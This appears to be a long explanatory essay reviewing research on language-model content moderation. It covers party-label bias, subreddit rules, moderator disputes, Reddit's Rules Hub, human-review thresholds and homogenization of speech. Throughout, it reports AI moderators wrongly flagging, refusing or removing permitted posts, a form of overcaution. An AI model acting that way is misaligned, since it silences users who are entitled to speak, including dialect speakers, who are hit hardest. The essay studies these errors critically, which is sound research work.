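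The experiment also doesn't show that models lean left or right without a persona, because the researchers picked extreme personas and instructed the models to play them. Models may still have leanings of their own. Civelli and colleagues cite a finding by Feng and colleagues that models pick up political views from their training text and then treat identity groups unequally. They also cite studies in which small changes in phrasing changed models' apparent politics, so a model's score on a political questionnaire may say little about how it will moderate.

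### Harmless comments from Republicans and Democrats

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing for party bias without a persona in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They took 5,000 comments from news sites that human annotators had not considered toxic. They added a short introduction to each, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented", and had three models rate its toxicity from 1 to 5. Any comment a model flagged as toxic counted as a false positive.

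| Speaker in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |
| A politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |

All three models flagged more comments when the supposed speaker was a Republican than when it was a Democrat. For GPT-4 Turbo, the difference was 8 comments out of 5,000, which may be chance. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrongly flagged 107 comments from "Republicans" and 68 from "Democrats". Mentioning a politician without naming a party also raised the false positive rate for every model, so part of the effect seems to come from the mention of politics in general.

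How the researchers asked the question could matter more than the speaker's party. In a separate test on 30,000 harmless comments, GPT-4o called 2,263 toxic when it had to answer yes or no, but gave only 502 a toxicity rating of 4 or 5. A platform worried about political bias could probably save more legitimate posts from both parties by changing the question than by removing the gap between the parties.

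Wang and colleagues also had the models imagine who wrote each comment and in what situation. The models' scenarios tended more towards politics, debate and conspiracy for comments they had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly left alone. This was especially clear for GPT-4 Turbo, even though it wrongly flagged the fewest comments. The researchers acknowledge, however, that an imagined scenario does not reliably show why a model flagged a comment.

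The party experiment tests prejudice against a speaker rather than against an opinion, because the researchers changed only the party label, and the comment did not have to express a Republican or Democratic view. Platforms also rarely label a post with its author's party, though a model might guess it from the post or the author's profile. The models tested are old, and GPT-4 Turbo's small gap may be a better guide to current models than the larger gaps of the weaker ones.

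### Opinions are the least tested kind of speech

None of these experiments gave a model a real platform's rules and a set of unpopular opinions that those rules allow. Very few published tests come close, so unpopular opinion is the least measured part of this subject. Researchers have imperfect estimates of error rates for dialect and slurs, but almost none for a civil argument against compulsory schooling or a scientific claim that most experts reject.

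Testing whether a model flags arguments because their conclusions are unpopular would be difficult. An argument for abolishing compulsory schooling and one for keeping it could have the same length and tone, but the first might mention children who never learn to read. A model that flagged the first argument might be reacting to the harm to children rather than the unpopular conclusion. Researchers would need many topics and several versions of each argument to separate these effects. For scientific claims, they would also have to check that the platform's misinformation rule allowed the claim on the day of the test.

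The results might soon be out of date. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested models on material that, in the researchers' view, needed little or no moderation. The models' most frequently refused topics barely overlapped. GPT-4.1 most often refused content about US political figures, GPT-5 content about abortion, and DeepSeek topics that are sensitive in China. OpenAI's moderation service also flagged the Chinese topics most often. Pro-Beijing bias is an unlikely explanation, and the cause may be that texts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre describe violence. The same model's treatment of a topic also changed over time, and the researchers did not have enough evidence to say whether current events or political pressure had caused the changes.

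## Can a model apply a community's own rules?

On Reddit, volunteers run many thousands of forums, called subreddits, and most add their own rules to the platform's. The comment "My grandfather always said the mill burned down in 1921" would be welcome in a forum that collects memories of a town, but a moderator would delete it from a history forum that accepts only answers with sources. The comment means the same thing in both forums, so a model could understand it and still make the wrong decision.

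Reading the forum's written rules may not be enough either. A beekeeping group might ban advertising but, by unwritten custom, let members offer spare queens for sale every spring. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) extracted such hidden criteria from Reddit communities and found that forums that seem to share a norm enforce it quite differently, for example in the language they tolerate. Moderators also leave few explanations. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied moderation logs covering 3.7 million comments in 24 subreddits and found an interpretable reason for only 594,000 (16%).

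### Approved comments that look offensive

Some of this unwritten practice shows up in the comments that moderators review and decide to keep. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) collected such comments from 49 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. One was "Calling a shit stain a shit stain isnt a smear campaign," and another was "Time for the mods to delete every single post again." On average, the approved comments were angrier and contained more swearing than comments that no moderator had reviewed, so they looked more like the removed ones. But other members also gave them the highest scores of the three groups.

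Developers of moderation software can rarely see which comments moderators have approved, so they usually train a classifier on removed comments and unreviewed ones. Samory trained simple word-frequency classifiers the same way. Their median accuracy was 74% at telling removed comments from unreviewed ones, but 58% at telling removed comments from approved ones. They recognised only 46% of the approved comments, so they would have removed more than half of what moderators had chosen to keep. Training on approved comments raised the accuracy to 66%.

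The classifiers made more mistakes on comments with swear words, sexual references or the word "you", although these and the other features Samory measured predicted the mistakes only weakly. Something about the approved comments had already drawn a moderator's attention, so the result is not a false positive rate for everyday posts. Classifiers this simple also lack a language model's background knowledge. But if the legitimate posts in a test are mostly ordinary chatter, any system will look better than it would on the posts that people actually report.

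### Tests with the rules in the prompt

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions and rules of 95 subreddits. For each subreddit, they sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that moderators had left up. In the median subreddit, GPT-3.5 made the same decision as the moderators 64% of the time. Its precision was 83%, and it caught 40% of the removed comments.

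Judging by the medians, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 8% of the permitted comments, even though only 13% of its errors were false positives. It caught 200 of the 500 removed comments, and for 83% of its flags to be correct, it must have flagged about 41 of the 500 permitted ones. In a real forum, far fewer than half of all comments break a rule. If 5% of 10,000 comments did, the same rates would produce 200 correct flags and about 780 wrong ones, so only 20% of the flags would be correct. Some of the "wrong" flags might be violations that moderators missed, but probably not most.

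The results varied widely between forums. On r/movies, precision was 95%. On r/askscience, where moderators need specialist knowledge, accuracy was only 38%, almost entirely because GPT-3.5 missed violations. It caught 11% of the removed comments, and 87% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that removed comments made up about two thirds of that sample, not half. On r/NSFW_GIF, a forum for sharing pornographic images, 68% of the errors were false positives. GPT-3.5 often flagged sexual content, which is the purpose of the forum.

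An update to the model changed the results more than rewording the prompt did. When Kumar and colleagues added Reddit's general etiquette or an instruction to think step by step, accuracy in three subreddits hardly changed. But between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, median precision rose from 75% to 83% while the share of violations caught fell from 63% to 40%. By the same calculation as before, the false positive rate fell from about 21% to 8%. A forum that removed everything the model flagged would have been much more tolerant in June than in March without its moderators changing anything, and the next update could just as easily have made it stricter.

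LLM-Mod, a 2024 experiment, likewise found that a language model recognised permitted posts well but violations poorly. Good performance on permitted posts suggests a low risk of false positives only if the test includes difficult permitted posts, and tests in later research often did not.

In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) used data from Lemmy, a network of independently run forums similar to Reddit whose moderation logs are public. They trained small BERT-based models to read a comment together with the forum's whole list of rules and pick the rule it broke, if any. A forum can therefore change its rules without retraining the model, as it could by putting a policy in a language model's prompt, but with much less computation. The best version separated violations from permitted comments with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers) of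 about 0.87, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

The models performed worse when Samory and colleagues tested them on 20 communities and 20 rules left out of the training data. The best model tended to err by calling comments safe, which protects legitimate speech. However, the researchers drew the safe comments at random from those that moderators had not removed, and excluded any that moderators had removed and later restored. The test therefore left out many of the legitimate comments that a system would be most likely to misjudge. Even a basic word-counting classifier scored 0.76 at recognising safe comments.

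Samory and colleagues also cite *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (Cao and colleagues, 2024) to argue that researchers' definitions of undesirable content often do not match what communities need. A toxicity detector may therefore flag swearing that a forum welcomes and be unable to detect that a polite answer lacks the required source.

### When moderators disagree

All of these tests treat the moderators' decision as the right answer, but moderators sometimes overrule one another. Alipour and colleagues looked for such cases in five years of logs, ending in November 2022 when ChatGPT came out. They called a comment disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions on it, such as removing and restoring it.

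Alipour and colleagues describe one in seven cases as disputed, but the underlying figure is 13.5% of logged actions. Each disputed comment involves at least two actions, so if the figure does refer to actions, at most about 8% of the comments were disputed. It is also unclear how many disputes were between people, because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. They report that 54% of the disputed actions came from cases without a bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, and only 8% began and ended with humans. Depending on which is right, disagreements between people make up roughly 1% to 7% of logged actions.

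Moderators could disagree much more often than the logs show, because most comments never got a second opinion. There were 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments, so at least 85% of the comments had only one. If one moderator removed a comment and nobody else looked at it, it counted as undisputed. But the 24 subreddits volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so other forums may have fewer disputes.

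Many disputes with bots had an obvious right answer. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic, transgender issues, searched for "tren". People usually restored the comment in disputes that began with a bot, but this doesn't give the bots' error rate, because removals that nobody reversed didn't count as disputes. In the political subreddits, moderators rarely reversed removals triggered by words like "idiot", even when commenters were talking about themselves. A language model that understood these comments could prevent many such mistakes.

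Disputes over trolling, harassment and brigading, in which members of one forum go to another to disrupt it, were also relatively common. These cases require a moderator to judge the writer's intent, and a sincere but strange question can look just like trolling. Alipour and colleagues found that when one moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator whose decision stood had served 51 days longer on average. They interpret this as experts correcting novices. But 51 days is a small difference when some moderators have served for years, so newer moderators probably overruled senior ones fairly often too.

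Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models each subreddit's name, description and rules and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. The test had 24,000 comments, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of final approvals and removals. Here are the macro-F1 scores of four of the models.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
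| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

On comments that people disagreed about, the models did about as well as chance or worse. Scores well below 0.5 probably mean that a model gave the same answer most of the time. Llama 3.3 70B matched moderators' removals slightly more often than their approvals. For an otherwise typical disputed comment, the published coefficients imply match rates of roughly 53% for removals and 49% for approvals, so the model would have removed about half of the disputed comments that a moderator wanted to keep.

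The low scores on undisputed comments are more surprising. One likely explanation is that a comment's text often does not show why moderators made their decision. About 40% of the comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing the whole thread, and if the test included such comments, nobody could have predicted those decisions from the text alone. For example, moderators removed a comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentioned buying during a quiet spell at work, which looks harmless without its thread. GPT-5 Mini also did no better than an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, which suggests that missing information mattered more than the models' ability. The strongest models of late 2026 might still do better, particularly if they could read the thread.

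Alipour and colleagues argue that disputed comments are inherently harder, so better models may not be enough. Their evidence is a measure called pointwise V-information, or PVI, which shows how much reading a comment helps a particular kind of model predict the final decision:

PVI = log₂ *p*(decision | comment) − log₂ *p*(decision)

Suppose moderators remove half of all comments. If a classifier reads a removed comment and gives removal a probability of 90%, the PVI is log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.85 bits. If it gives removal only 10%, the PVI is about −2.3 bits, which means the text misled the classifier. Comments that people disagreed about had lower PVI than undisputed ones at almost every level of difficulty. But the classifier was RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, and it read only the comment. The text of disputed comments was a poor guide for that classifier,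 and a model that also knew the thread and the author's history might classify some of them easily.

Other comments have no single right answer, however capable the model is or however much context it has. Suppose six of a forum's ten moderators would keep a comment and four would remove it. A model that keeps it will agree with a randomly chosen moderator 60% of the time, and no model can do better. Alipour and colleagues treated the last action as correct, so whether a removal counted as a false positive could depend on which moderator reviewed the comment last. Majumdar and colleagues faced the same problem with rude posts, on which their own annotators often disagreed. An error rate would be more useful if it covered only comments on which several moderators had independently agreed, with the share of contested comments reported separately.

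### Reddit's Rules Hub

In August 2026, Reddit announced Rules Hub, a language model moderator for its forums. It judges whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a rule, according to *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026). Automod, the bot that many subreddits already use, mostly looks for particular words and patterns. Under a rule against insulting other members, Rules Hub could therefore catch an insult that no word list contains and spare a commenter who calls themselves an idiot.

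Moderators write the rules and choose whether the model sends a post that it thinks breaks them to a queue for review, filters it or removes it. A legitimate post that the model misreads stays visible if it is queued. If it is filtered, it is hidden until a moderator has looked at it, which is how filtering works in Reddit's existing tools. If it is removed, it stays down unless someone notices the mistake.

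Moderators can also try a rule on old posts before turning it on, and afterwards they can read logs of what the system did and why. The trial could be a good test of over-enforcement. If a rule flagged 60 of a forum's last 5,000 comments, a moderator could read all 60 in about half an hour. If 15 were harmless, the rule's precision would be 75% and its false positive rate about 0.3%. The moderator might also discover that the rule forbids a custom everyone likes, and rewrite the rule. But a trial can reveal only mistakes about the kinds of speech in the old posts. If nobody in the forum has yet written in Singlish, the trial will not show how the model treats it.

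Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities, then offered it to newly created ones, and plans a wider release later in 2026. None of the launch reports by Horne, The Next Web or Social Media Today includes an error rate, and the number of communities in the test doesn't show how often the tool's decisions were right. Social Media Today warns that false positives may increase as moderators step back from judging posts directly, though it also reports that Reddit has promised a high level of human oversight.

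Some moderators were unimpressed with Rules Hub. *Reddit mods*, a newsletter item by Scott summarising the discussion on Reddit, quotes one who called Automod "load bearing" and said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod but said that replacing it was still the goal. One moderator's count is weak evidence about other forums, and it concerns rules the tool cannot enforce rather than legitimate posts it removes. But it fits an earlier result from Kumar and colleagues' test, in which GPT-3.5 at least once cited 87% of the rules that forbid something, but only 71% of the rules about format.

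Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace the existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. It has also promised not to change how forums enforce their rules until it has tested the replacements with moderators, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Starting with new forums may be riskier than it seems. They have few old posts to test a rule on, and because their customs are still forming, the model's decisions could influence what becomes normal there.

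### Sending uncertain cases to people

A common compromise between trusting the model and reading every comment is to use two thresholds. The system removes a comment if the model's score for a violation is above, say, 0.95, and leaves it up if the score is below 0.40. Moderators see only the comments in between. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous comments to several moderators or to more experienced ones, though they did not test either arrangement.

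This can still be a lot of work for volunteers. In a forum with 10,000 comments a week, referring 3% of them would mean 300 decisions. At half a minute each, those would take two and a half hours, or seven and a half if three moderators judge every comment. Half a minute is optimistic, since the referred comments are the harder ones and often require reading the thread. Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderation is worth at least $3.4 million a year, and research on burnout among the volunteers.

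If the volunteers fall behind, a legitimate comment that was filtered may not reappear for two days, by which time everyone may have left the conversation. Moderators could shrink the queue by lowering the threshold for automatic removal from 0.95 to 0.85, but then the system would delete some comments that a person would have approved. They could instead raise the lower threshold, which would shrink the queue without any extra removals but leave up more violations.

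Referring comments to a person works best when the model can detect ambiguity, as in a remark that could be either teasing or bullying. It helps much less with unfamiliar speech, because the model may give a wrong verdict with high confidence. On a beekeeping forum, "Killed the queen on Sunday" could score 0.97 under a rule against violence, so it would never be referred to a beekeeper for review. The disinformation detectors that Lucas and colleagues tested were very confident in most of their false alarms about dialect, so sending only the less confident verdicts to a person would have caught fewer than one in five of those errors.

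Checking that the model's confidence is accurate on average does not solve this. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 9,500 of them right, so its confidence looks accurate overall. If 200 of the decisions concern speakers of one dialect and 100 of those are wrong, the model is right only half the time about them and 96% of the time about everyone else. The system would still remove the dialect speakers' comments without human review.

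Moderators who know their forum can avoid some of these mistakes by ignoring the model's confidence. The beekeepers could have the system send everything it flags as violent to the queue, even at a score of 0.99, since their members talk about killing queens all summer. But moderators have to anticipate the problem, which is harder when the unusual speech comes from a newcomer.

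## Does automated enforcement make discussion more uniform?

A newcomer whose comments keep disappearing may give up on a forum or learn to write like everyone else. Either way, the discussion loses some of its variety of people, dialects, opinions or styles. Researchers call this loss homogenization. Automated enforcement could cause it in four ways: unusual posts disappear, their authors leave, authors who stay censor or disguise what they write, and many platforms use the same model and repeat its mistakes. There is some evidence on each, but apparently nobody has compared the variety of speech on a platform before and after it automated its moderation.

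### Posts disappear

Unless error rates are very high, wrongful removals barely change the overall mix of posts. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 legitimate posts are in a dialect, and a model wrongly removes 5% of those and 1% of the rest. Readers would see 190 dialect posts among 9,892, so the dialect's share would fall from 2% to 1.9%. If the error rates were instead 46.3% and 9.0%, as with Sap and colleagues' 2019 classifier, the share would fall to 1.2%.

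Authors would notice wrongful removals much sooner than readers would. If a model wrongly removes 1% of legitimate posts and its mistakes are independent, someone who writes 50 legitimate posts has about a 39% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). At an error rate of 5%, the chance is 92%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because someone who often uses a phrase that the model misreads will lose several posts. At the same overall error rate, clustering means that fewer authors lose posts, but those who do lose more of them and have more reason to leave.

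Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. About 13% said the platform had removed something they posted, and 14% believed it had limited how many people saw their videos. Disabled respondents reported more of both, even among people who had posted about controversial topics. But marginalised groups did not always report more removals. Among people without disabilities, the published model implies that about 17% of women and nonbinary people who were not straight reported a removal, compared with 15% of straight men, 8% of straight women and 4% of gay and bisexual men.

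Nobody checked whether these removals were mistakes. An earlier survey by Haimson and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues summarise, asked users what kinds of posts they had had removed. Black and transgender users often described posts about their own experiences that followed the rules, while conservatives more often described posts that broke rules on hate speech or misinformation. If those descriptions are accurate, wrongful removals fell more heavily on Black and transgender users, although all three groups reported many removals.

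### Authors leave

Only 3% of the people in the TikTok survey had stopped using the app, and just one of them gave too much moderation as a reason. This is somewhat reassuring, but the survey may have missed people who left long ago, because the researchers recruited through a filter for TikTok use. Creators who earn money have more at stake. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) points out that TikTok's creator fund required 10,000 followers and 100,000 views, so a creator whose content is suppressed could lose income as well as an audience.

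The best evidence on how people react to automated removals comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments by American adults. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook usually hid comments with fairly high scores and deleted those above a higher threshold. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold were nearly alike, so the researchers could compare what the commenters did next almost as if Facebook had chosen at random which comments to delete.

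Deletion depended on user reports and other systems as well as the threshold, so the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised that probability by 40 percentage points and lowered later commenting by two comments, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 2 / 0.4 = 5 fewer comments.

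People who lost a comment for the first time made 4.6 fewer comments over the next week than people just below the deletion threshold, who averaged 13. After four weeks, the estimated loss was two comments, and the data were consistent with no loss or a loss of ten. One deletion apparently drives few people away, but the study followed them for only a month. It also compared deleting comments with hiding them, not with leaving them alone.

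Deleting a comment also led other people to comment less. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion led to about 13 fewer later comments, but the number that Facebook hid or deleted fell by only about one, which suggests that Facebook would have left up about 12 of the 13 missing comments. Those comments may have been part of an unwelcome quarrel or a conversation that people would have enjoyed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted comments and violations but did not measure the variety of what people wrote.

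Explaining a removal may make people more willing to stay. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, found that Reddit users who received an explanation or had read the guidelines were more likely to consider a removal fair and to post again. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) studied people who only saw an explanation given to someone else. In 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits, these bystanders went on to post and interact more than a matched group of similar users who had seen none.

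However, more posting does not necessarily mean more variety, and neither result includes a measure of variety. An explanation also teaches people what the moderator expects. If the removal was a mistake, a clear and polite explanation could persuade the author to avoid a legitimate way of speaking.

### Authors censor or disguise themselves

Studies that count later violations cannot easily detect this kind of self-censorship. On Facebook, first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted in the week after a deletion, a reduction equal to about half the average for people just below the deletion threshold. The effect lasted for at least four weeks. But much the same software judged the later comments, so a beekeeper who switched from "killed the queen" to "replaced the queen" would have counted as better behaved, although the first phrase broke no rule.

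Studies of human moderators have a similar gap. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Moderators there often take hours to remove a comment, and some people comment again in the meantime. These people make a good comparison group because they have broken a rule but don't yet know that they will lose the comment. Removal reduced violations immediately afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence that it made people less toxic, more persuasive or more active. They did not measure variety, and they could not measure the effects of wrongful removals because they assumed that moderators never delete acceptable comments.

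*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, does use the word "self-censorship", but defines it as a severe drop in posting. Its formula gave a 50% probability of self-censorship to someone whose posting fell by about 84%. Across 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, self-censorship was lowest after removals by bots, higher after removals by named moderators and highest after removals by a shared "modteam" account. Someone who posted as often as before but gave up their dialect or kept quiet about politics would probably count as compliant.

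The comparison between bots and people is also uncertain. Bots probably handle more formatting errors and fewer insults than human moderators do, and having a post removed for a missing tag hurts less than being called abusive. The researchers identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in usernames, and many of these bots probably searched for words and patterns instead of using a language model.

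Other users keep their opinions but disguise their words. Algospeak is coded vocabulary that people use to get past real or imagined automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". It lets legitimate posts stay up, and shared codes can strengthen a group's sense of belonging. It also makes variety harder to measure, because a forum that adopts ten new code words has a larger vocabulary even if its members now feel less free to speak plainly.

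Disguise can protect harmful posts too. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a study of Instagram's ban on 17 tags that promoted eating disorders. Users invented variants of the tags, used them more often than the originals and attached them to more harmful material. A language model may recognise such codes better than a list of banned words, and Meta says its new systems can adapt to them. That would help catch people who promote eating disorders, but it could also catch people who use the same codes to discuss their recovery, if the model misreads their posts.

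Fewer moderation mistakes might not reduce self-censorship much, because people act on what they believe about moderation, and they learn about it from friends and news stories as well as from their own experience. In the TikTok survey, nonbinary respondents were more convinced than men that the algorithm censored posts about social justice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported losing such posts. With only 24 nonbinary respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

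### Many platforms repeat one model's mistakes

Someone who loses a legitimate post on one platform can often publish it on another. Posting elsewhere helps less if both platforms use the same model. Suppose 1,000 people each publish a legitimate post on three platforms, and each platform wrongly removes 10% of legitimate posts.

| Platforms that remove the post | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
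|---|---|---|
| None | 729 posts | 900 posts |
| One | 243 posts | 0 |
| Two | 27 posts | 0 |
| All three | 1 post | 100 posts |

Suppose 1,000 people each submit a legitimate post to three platforms, and each platform wrongly removes 10% of these posts. If the platforms make mistakes independently, the chance that a post is removed from all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share a model that gives the same answer each time, the chance is 10%. The platforms make 300 wrongful removals in both cases, and more posts escape removal altogether with a shared model. But the shared model's removals all fall on the same 100 people, who cannot publish their posts on any of the three platforms.

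Computer scientists, philosophers and legal scholars have studied this problem mainly in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, concerns employers who choose between their own judgment and a shared algorithm. If two employers both use the algorithm and it ranks an excellent applicant near the bottom, both will pass that person over. An employer using its own judgment might not have made that mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that each employer can have good reason to choose a slightly more accurate algorithm, even when they would hire better people overall if they all judged for themselves. Similarly, each forum might sensibly choose the most accurate moderation model, but then the same people's posts would be misinterpreted on every forum.

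*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, calls the result outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The researchers proposed that this happens more when systems share components such as training data. Their tests supported this for training data, but gave mixed results when systems adapted the same underlying model in different ways. Two forums that use the same model with different rules may therefore share fewer mistakes than the table suggests.

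A moderator's harmless quirk can also become unfair when it is repeated across many forums. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that one arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it affects, but that arbitrary exclusion becomes a moral concern when the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, make decisions in many places. One forum moderator who hates puns is a nuisance, but if a popular model mistook puns for insults, people who make them could lose their posts on hundreds of forums.

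Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against some of these criticisms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. This argument does not apply to moderation, because a platform has no fixed number of posts to keep. Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent algorithms exclude fewer people when everyone who scores above a fixed threshold gets a job. Many platforms moderate with a fixed threshold, although it would be an odd way to hire.

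Their other arguments apply better. Human decision-makers share prejudices, so replacing one model with many people does not make mistakes independent. A single model's bias may also be easier to find and correct. But they worry that a shared system explores too little. If it rejects an unfamiliar option early, nobody gathers the evidence that would show the option was good. Likewise, if a moderation model removes every post in an unfamiliar style, readers can't show that they enjoy it.

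The overlap between different models' mistakes is hard to measure. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. This measure doesn't work for yes-or-no moderation decisions, because two moderators that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure there is how often they are wrong about the same posts.

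A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to this. If 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to independent random rankings, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every model may have been right to reject some of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly points out that two unrelated models can both fail a question just because it is hard.

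Correlated forecasting errors can make the overlap between models look too large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two models guessing at random around 50% would both be far too low for every event that happened and far too high for every event that didn't, so their errors would be strongly correlated even if the models had nothing in common.

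Models trained on the same data can disagree about individual posts and still share most of their mistakes. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a small language model 40 times to detect toxic text, changing only the random numbers used in training. They kept 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. At least two versions disagreed on 34% of texts, including some on which human annotators had been unanimous. Whether a platform removed such a text would depend on which version the platform used.

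The 34% figure overstates how much the versions differed, because a text counts even if only one of the 35 versions disagreed with the rest. A typical pair disagreed on only 8.3% of texts. On one difficult collection, the published model was wrong on 36% of texts, and pairs of versions disagreed on about 8.7%. When two versions disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong. If each version was wrong on about 36% of the texts, both would have been wrong on roughly 32%, so they shared nearly nine in ten of their mistakes. An author would therefore gain little extra protection from a second platform that used a retrained version of the first platform's model.

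Models from different companies probably overlap less than this, since Fasching and Lelkes found large disagreements between seven systems about hate speech. But the overlap may be greatest for the speech most at risk. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* cites audits of several language models that found wrongful flags to be more common for content about identity. Nobody seems to have measured how often the main moderation models all flag the same legitimate post. That figure would replace the 0.1% or 10% in the example.

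### How moderation can protect variety

Abuse on an unmoderated forum can drive minority members away faster than a model's mistakes would. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 members write in a minority dialect, and abuse drives out 20 of them in a year. If a model stopped the abuse but wrongly removed enough posts to make five dialect speakers leave, 45 would remain instead of 30. The wrongful removals would do real harm, but the forum would be more varied with the model than without it.

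Some evidence supports the first half of this argument, that moderation reduces abuse. On Facebook, deleting a comment in a short thread reduced later violations by other people as well as by its author. After Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015, members who stayed on the site cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, according to a study that Srinivasan and colleagues cite. These studies did not show whether the targets of the abuse spoke more freely afterwards, which is the part of the argument about variety.

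Human moderators enforce conformity too. In 2019, the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed content featuring disabled people. Moderators can also share a dislike of an accent or dialect without any written instruction. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention a study of Wikipedia in which algorithmic flagging led to fairer outcomes, though the effects varied between language editions. It is therefore fair to compare a language model with the moderators it would replace, who may be worse.

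Cheap models could even increase variety between communities. A small forum that cannot find enough volunteers may have to accept the platform's general rules, but a model could enforce rules the forum's members wrote, as Reddit's Rules Hub is meant to do. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a system that goes further by giving a language model relevant passages from texts collected from minority communities, which it uses to give feedback on insensitive speech about Indigenous ethnic and religious minorities. A forum that did this would still be using a widely shared model, but the model would have knowledge it might otherwise lack.

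This benefit depends on the model following local rules when they conflict with what it learned in training. The tests on Reddit comments suggest that this is difficult, at least when the model is not given the thread. Forums could also keep different rules from one another while discussion within each becomes more uniform, because each tolerates its own dissenters less.

### How to test for a loss of variety

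Differences in comment length can distort measures of how varied a discussion is. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressives had not. Liu withdrew the finding in November. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, explains that the software used to compare 6.1 million comments rated longer comments as more similar, regardless of content. Conservatives' comments shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, which made them appear increasingly varied. This apparent growth in variety stopped when the comments stopped getting shorter.

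Comparing only comments of similar length reduced the apparent effect from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. The original measure also produced almost the same graph when Liu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, a simple check that could have revealed the problem at the start. Moderation could produce the same false result, because people who have had posts removed may start writing shorter ones.

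Writing assistants are another possible cause of uniformity. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) cites research linking the use of these assistants on Reddit to a loss of stylistic variety. A researcher who makes a simple comparison of a forum before and after it adopted a model moderator could mistake changes caused by writing assistants, an election or new members for effects of the moderator.

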